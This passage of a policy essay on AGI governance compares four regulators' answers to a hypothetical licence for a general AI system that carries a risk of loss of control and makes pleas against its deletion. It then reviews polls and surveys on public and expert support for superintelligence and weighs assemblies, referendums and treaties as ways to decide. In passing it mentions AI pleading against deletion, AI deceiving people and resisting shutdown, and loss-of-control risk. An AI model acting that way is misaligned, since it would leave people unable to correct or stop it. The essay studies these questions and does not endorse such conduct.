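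The drug would arrive in 20 years without AI, in 14 with a narrow system built for biology, and in 10 with the general system. The narrow system would replace almost no workers and couldn't escape human control. The experts who tested the general system disagree about how likely it is that people would lose control of it and everyone in the country would die, with some estimating 0.1% and others 1%.

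| | Narrow system | General system, 0.1% risk | General system, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years the drug arrives early | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths prevented | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths from loss of control | about 0 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Net deaths prevented | 600,000 | 940,000 | 400,000 |

The general system does better than the narrow one if the risk is below about 0.67%, because 400,000 extra deaths prevented ÷ 60,000,000 people = 0.0067. (A catastrophe in one country might well spread, but so might the drug. Counting years of life instead of deaths would change the balance too, since a catastrophe would also kill children.)

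**The humanist regulator** licenses the narrow system and refuses the general one, even at the lower risk. Her refusal would mean 340,000 more expected deaths than granting the application, so she owes the public an explanation. She would say that granting it would take worthwhile work away from 5 million people and make the country depend on a machine for its most important decisions. If she agreed with Suleyman, she might also allow a restricted version that only researched ageing and needed human approval for each experiment. She treats the pleas as a reason to refuse, because the company can't show that it hasn't built something that deserves personhood.

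**The transhumanist regulator** would grant the licence at a risk of 0.1%, provided that everyone could get the drug and that the profits supported the displaced workers. At 1%, she would start with the narrow system and order more tests of the general one. A year of testing might delay the drug by a year and lead to 100,000 deaths, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 0.17 percentage points. At 0.1%, removing the whole risk would save only 60,000 lives, enough to justify a delay of at most about seven months. If she also counted future generations, she would wait much longer. She would also forbid the company to delete the system and require it to store a copy, as a cheap precaution in case the pleas mean something.

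**The neutral regulator** sets aside the claim that work gives life its purpose, but she counts the workers' lost income along with the deaths. At a 0.1% risk that everyone dies, she would probably grant the licence, with insurance and support for people who lost their jobs. At 1% she would refuse, because the narrow system does better by standards that nearly everyone shares. She would find 0.5% harder, because the general system would still come out ahead, with 700,000 deaths prevented against 600,000, but many citizens would reasonably refuse a 1-in-200 chance that everyone dies, whatever the benefit. She asks scientists whether the system can suffer and leaves aside whether it is anyone's equal.

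**The regulator who ignores AGI** would divide the application by use. Medical officials would judge the research on ageing, while unions and employers would negotiate over each trade. She distrusts both risk estimates and asks who produced them and how. She might then allow trials in a few hospitals and firms, as Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend, and stop them if people were losing jobs without getting better services. She would learn a good deal about employment from the trials but much less about loss of control, which might happen only once and wouldn't be confined to any one trade. So she would need to give someone authority over the system as a whole, even if nobody called it AGI.

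If engineers then eliminated the risk and found convincing evidence that the system felt nothing, the transhumanist and neutral regulators would approve it, and the fourth would extend her trials. The humanist could still refuse it because of its effects on work and self-government, but the system would now prevent 400,000 more deaths than the narrow one.

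## Who should decide whether AGI is wanted

Each of the four regulators in the licence case made a decision for 60 million people, some of whom would object to her deciding for them, whatever she chose. These objectors think AI governance doesn't need its own position on whether AGI is wanted, but must settle who decides, by what method, and on what question.

### A ban until the public agrees

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

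Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". That describes only the first condition. The second lets the public decide whether superintelligence is desirable, so people could still refuse it even if scientists agreed that it was perfectly safe.

The Statement doesn't specify which public must agree, what question people must answer, or how large a majority counts as strong. It aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, according to its preamble, which Zvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign can do that without setting a threshold, but a law that required public agreement would have to set one.

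One possible definition of buy-in comes from the Future of Life Institute's own polling. For its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, then chose whether and how it should be developed. The pollsters counted people as "bought in" if they would leave development to normal business processes or wanted it as quickly as possible, and as "not bought in" if they never wanted it developed, or wanted it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

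By this definition, 16% were bought in, 16% were ambiguous and 64% were not bought in. The 64% consisted of 30% who said never and 34% who were waiting for proof of safety.

Suppose scientists then reached a consensus and everyone believed them. The 34% would have no stated objection left, and together with the 16% already in favor they would make up 50%. If all the ambiguous people joined them, the total would be 66%. A 64% majority for a ban would have become 50% to 66% support for lifting it, without anybody changing their values. The ban would probably be lifted under a simple-majority rule, but it would stay under a two-thirds rule.

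Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible. If so, his 95% includes people who would leave superintelligence to ordinary business and people who weren't sure.

### How paired statements steer answers

The Future of Life Institute ran another poll to accompany its Pro-Human AI Declaration. *New Poll* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Most of the headline results come from pairs of opposing statements.

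In the main pair, the first statement describes AI that serves people and doesn't replace them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, the law protects children, relationships and privacy, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, AI develops quickly, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%. In a narrower pair, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control and 11% preferred to give it more independence to gain speed and scale.

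The poll's sponsor had an interest in the result. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the Institute would spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign it had launched ten days before the poll. The poll's wording is a bigger problem than its sponsor, though, since an organisation with a campaign can still run an honest poll.

The main pair of statements combines several questions. In a group of 100 voters, 30 might want AI to slow down, 50 might want it to move fast but with strict protection for children, and 20 might want it to move fast with few rules. If the 50 care more about protecting children than about speed, the first statement wins by 80 to 20, even though 70 voters want AI to move fast. The first statement also includes no drawbacks. If respondents read that human control might delay a cure for dementia, they would at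 least have to think about it.

On superintelligence, respondents rated a single principle rather than a pair. The principle was that developing superintelligence should be prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. About 69% agreed and 9% disagreed, so more than a fifth did neither. This is better evidence, but the principle combines both of the Statement's conditions, so the result can't show how many people would still object once superintelligence was safe.

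The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls voters on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). When the alternative was to allow a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban it, but only 38% did when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. Support for oversight in general was steadier, and *The AI Safety Majority* puts it between 59% and 78% across eight wordings. Voters' support for rules therefore seems consistent, while their support for a ban depends on the alternative offered.

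Campaigners of every kind can misuse polls. ITIF, the think tank that opposed the Sanders and Casar bill, criticizes an AI survey by Blue Rose Research in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). The survey's last slide showed that the firm was looking for messages that increase support for Democrats.

### Polls without a campaign

News organisations and universities have asked plainer questions. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about how fast AI is developing (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI is good for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) covers regulation, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico poll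 about an AI pause.

| Poll | When, and who answered | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | October 2026, US adults | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026, US adults | AI's effect on society | Bad 57%, good 42% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026, 1,330 US citizens | Government action to regulate AI | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
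| Politico | September 2026, Americans | More advanced AI models | Pause 48%, continue 31% |

These results support the Future of Life Institute's broad finding, though with smaller majorities. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, close to the Institute's 77%.

Few people want to stop AI altogether. YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults between 16 and 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. One policy seems unlikely to deliver both without an agreement between the two countries.

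In the same month, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The two results are compatible because someone can want both a permanent ban on superintelligence and better medical software.

There is less evidence from other countries. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66% of people in Britain back close regulation of AI firms "even if it slows down development and innovation". That wording is fairer than the paired statements because it mentions a downside of regulation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising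 issue in rich democracies. However, people who want stricter rules on AI may still want AGI.

### Safe, or wanted?

Most of these survey questions concern speed, regulation or AI in general. But in 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford asked Americans directly whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence". Support was mixed, and people expected such machines to do more harm than good (Zhang 2019).

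Later surveys have more often combined the question of whether people want AGI with the question of its dangers. In September 2023, for example, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* observed that public debate covered only how to control such a machine, not whether people wanted one.

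The best recent clue is the share of people who said "never" in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It was 30% for superhuman AI and 17% for "expert-level AI", which matches skilled humans across many tasks and is close to AGI. This measure is imperfect because some people may say never only because they don't believe anyone could make the machine safe, and some who are waiting for proof of safety may think of other objections once they have it.

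The same survey suggests that many people hold both humanist and transhumanist views. 58% of respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53% said the same of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. But 65% called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop it. Since 58% and 65% add up to 123%, at least 23% of respondents must have accepted both the first and last of these reasons. A poll that asked about only one reason could therefore make the public look either transhumanist or humanist, depending on which it chose.

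Bostrom argues that old people should generally want superintelligence sooner because they have less time left. The ABC poll fits his argument: 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over. But in the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who supported superhuman AI were younger than average, and people who didn't were older. The two polls asked about different things, and neither gives a government good reason to hurry toward superintelligence on old people's behalf.

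Nearly everyone in these polls was thinking about the AI they already knew. In the ABC poll, half said AI was good for them personally, but most said it was bad for society. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* finds a similar split between people who think about their own use of AI and those who think about its effects on everyone. The second perspective is more relevant to AGI, because nobody could avoid AGI's effects by not using it.

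### What AI researchers want

The Statement's other condition is scientific consensus, so researchers' opinions matter too. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% company employees. According to Teun van der Weij's summary, about 77% gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly.

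A researcher could easily want AGI with an acceptable balance of risks, so the choice between these two options doesn't show opposition to AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that only a minority wanted to halt AGI research until there was a way to fully control the results, while the majority either opposed a halt or thought it unenforceable. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, so those who answered on AGI may not be typical. For example, only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body (AAAI 2025).

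In another survey of researchers that year, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% thought that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI. But four in ten rejected developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% favoured it, so at least some of the researchers who expected AGI did not favour developing AI at full speed.

In the most recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29.1% expected it to be bad. Even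 a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of more than nine points.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for less than a ban. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories think AI could make the future dramatically better, but want society to have "the option to buy time". They don't say whether AGI is desirable, but they want the world to be able to act on an answer. It can't do that now because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

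*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and the public a related question, whether governments should ban AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale with zero as its midpoint, the public was close to neutral, averaging −0.13, while the researchers clearly opposed a ban, averaging −0.91. The researchers were almost exactly neutral, at 0.06, on whether developers should actively try to build such AI. Opposing a ban while staying neutral on building it is roughly what a neutralist would recommend.

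Wording also affects which experts answer a survey. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to an earlier survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to threaten humanity's existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If researchers like him decline, the results will overstate how worried the field is.

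### A right to take part, and a fear of the result

In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, published in The Irish Times, the economics commentator Martin Wolf argues that citizens have a right to take part in debates about dangerous new technologies because a democracy is a shared political project. He has been told that he has no right to comment on AI because he isn't an expert, and he rejects this. If technology executives ever had a special right to decide such things, he thinks they lost it through the damage that social media did to young people and to reliable information.

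Wolf says that citizens had the same right when scientists invented the atomic bomb. But the American government built the bomb in secret, and the public learned of it after Hiroshima. The example shows that the right is worth little if people can use it only once the technology exists.

Many AI researchers seem content with that order of events. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation surveyed more than 4,000 of them in over 90 countries, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025) reports that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". People consulted downstream can help decide how hospitals use a system, but only after others have decided whether to build it.

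Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, distrusts the public process more. The libertarian columnist Rikki Schlott put the question to him in a conversation with Max Tegmark, in which both men agreed that governments should regulate AI. Etzioni said he wanted "good solutions, not popular ones", and was terrified of what democracy does when it regulates something people don't understand, especially out of fear fanned by cynical politicians.

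He has some evidence on his side, since a popular aim can easily produce a bad statute. The Sanders and Casar bill is popular, but its clause on precursors may outlaw AI that companies already use, and few of the voters who told Data for Progress they supported the bill can have known that.

But Etzioni's argument applies better to safety than to desirability. An engineer knows more than a truck driver about whether an off-switch will work, but not about whether the driver would be better off in a world without truck driving, or whether living to 300 is worth the loss of human control. It isn't clear what a good answer to those questions could be, other than one the people affected would accept after thinking it over.

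Questions of value are hard to separate from questions of fact in practice, because what people want depends on the facts. A voter might oppose AGI if narrow systems can cure cancer and support it if they can't. She needs experts to tell her which is true, and those experts often work for the companies that want to build AGI.

The polls also don't show that people fear AI because they know little about it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey included a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. (The quiz covered AI's ability to deceive people and resist shutdown, so it partly measured who had heard the warnings.) But 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. An even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported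 both. More information would not clearly make the public more or less supportive of AI development.

### People who don't get a vote

Even if every American agreed to superintelligence, about 96% of the world's population would have had no say. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, speaking about AI companies, said that nobody had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and added, "We did", but the Institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

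*The perpetual technological cage*, by a signatory of the Statement, argues that unless a global consensus governs the development of superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. But it is hard to decide what counts as a global consensus. If each country has one vote, Iceland counts as much as India. Giving each person one vote would give China and India together more than a third of the total, and nobody can be sure how freely Chinese citizens would be able to answer. If a single country can block the rest, the world may never approve AGI, but if it can't, people in a country that refuses will live with AGI against their will.

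People not yet born can't say whether they want AGI, although AAAI lists their interests among the open questions in making AI serve human preferences. Counting their interests favours a longer wait for AGI, as in Bostrom's timing model. Voters can take those interests into account, as parents and grandparents do. Governments can also appoint someone to speak for future people, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner.

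But a commissioner can only guess what people in 2150 would want, and their wishes will partly depend on what we do now. People who grow up with AGI may find life without it unthinkable, while people who grow up under a ban may regard AGI much as we regard human cloning. Either generation could approve of the decision that shaped it, so later approval would tell us little about whether the decision was right. A commissioner could more safely insist that later generations be alive and able to change course.

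### Parliaments, ballots, assemblies and treaties

Legislatures already have the authority to decide. They can hold hearings, amend a law that covers the wrong systems, and repeal it later. Their weakness is that voters choose legislators based on many issues at once. Someone who agrees with a party about AGI may disagree with it about taxes, and in the AP-NORC poll few Americans thought that either main party had an advantage in handling AI. Whether a legislature passes a ban may therefore reveal little about what people want.

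A referendum would ask voters directly, but if a question's wording can move support for banning a data centre by 19 points, it could easily decide a close vote on AGI. One remedy is to ask two questions, as New Zealand did in 1992, when it asked voters whether they wanted to change the electoral system and, separately, which alternative they preferred. The first question might be whether the country should allow AGI if it were safe, and the second how much risk people would accept. The results would then distinguish voters who object to AGI itself from those who only fear an accident.

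A citizens' assembly gives people time to learn about an issue before they judge it. Organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, question experts and draft recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 worldwide. It cites growing evidence that assemblies reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned proposals, but admits that they are slow, expensive and hard to expand.

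EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 residents met in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 people. The proposals centre on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Meaningful human control is close to the humanist demand that people stay in charge. But a member could support all three themes and still want AGI, provided that it was transparent and people could control it.

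In spring 2026, 99 stakeholders met in Edinburgh for a day-long assembly on AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that their recommendations support a proper citizens' assembly on AI. Their proposals did not centre on whether AGI is desirable, and there is still little evidence of what ordinary people would conclude about that after several weekends of study.

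An assembly of 40 is also too small to stand in for a vote. Suppose 55% of a country would support AGI after careful thought. If organisers picked 40 people purely at random, there would be about a one-in-five chance that most of them opposed it. With 1,000 people, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. A small assembly is more useful for working out the reasons and drafting the question than for giving the final answer. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) makes the related point that believing in public deliberation doesn't settle which questions about AI an assembly is suited to.

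Some people want a global assembly. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) proposes one whose members would be chosen by lot, serve for no more than two or three years and work several hours a week. It could include people from countries without free elections. However, no government would have to obey it, and AI companies would have even less reason to.

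Only a treaty could bind several countries at once. Wolf wants the United States and China to agree on a form of AI disarmament, and cites the historian Niall Ferguson's argument that the race between American companies can't be controlled without an agreement between the two governments. But Wolf expects the attempt to regulate AI to fail. Of the four methods, a treaty would also give citizens the least direct say, because diplomats would negotiate it and the Chinese public couldn't vote out a government that signed a bad one.

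These methods work better together. An assembly could draft the question, voters in each democracy could answer it, and their governments could negotiate a treaty based on the results. If the treaty ran for 20 years, a child born this year would be old enough to vote on whether to renew it.
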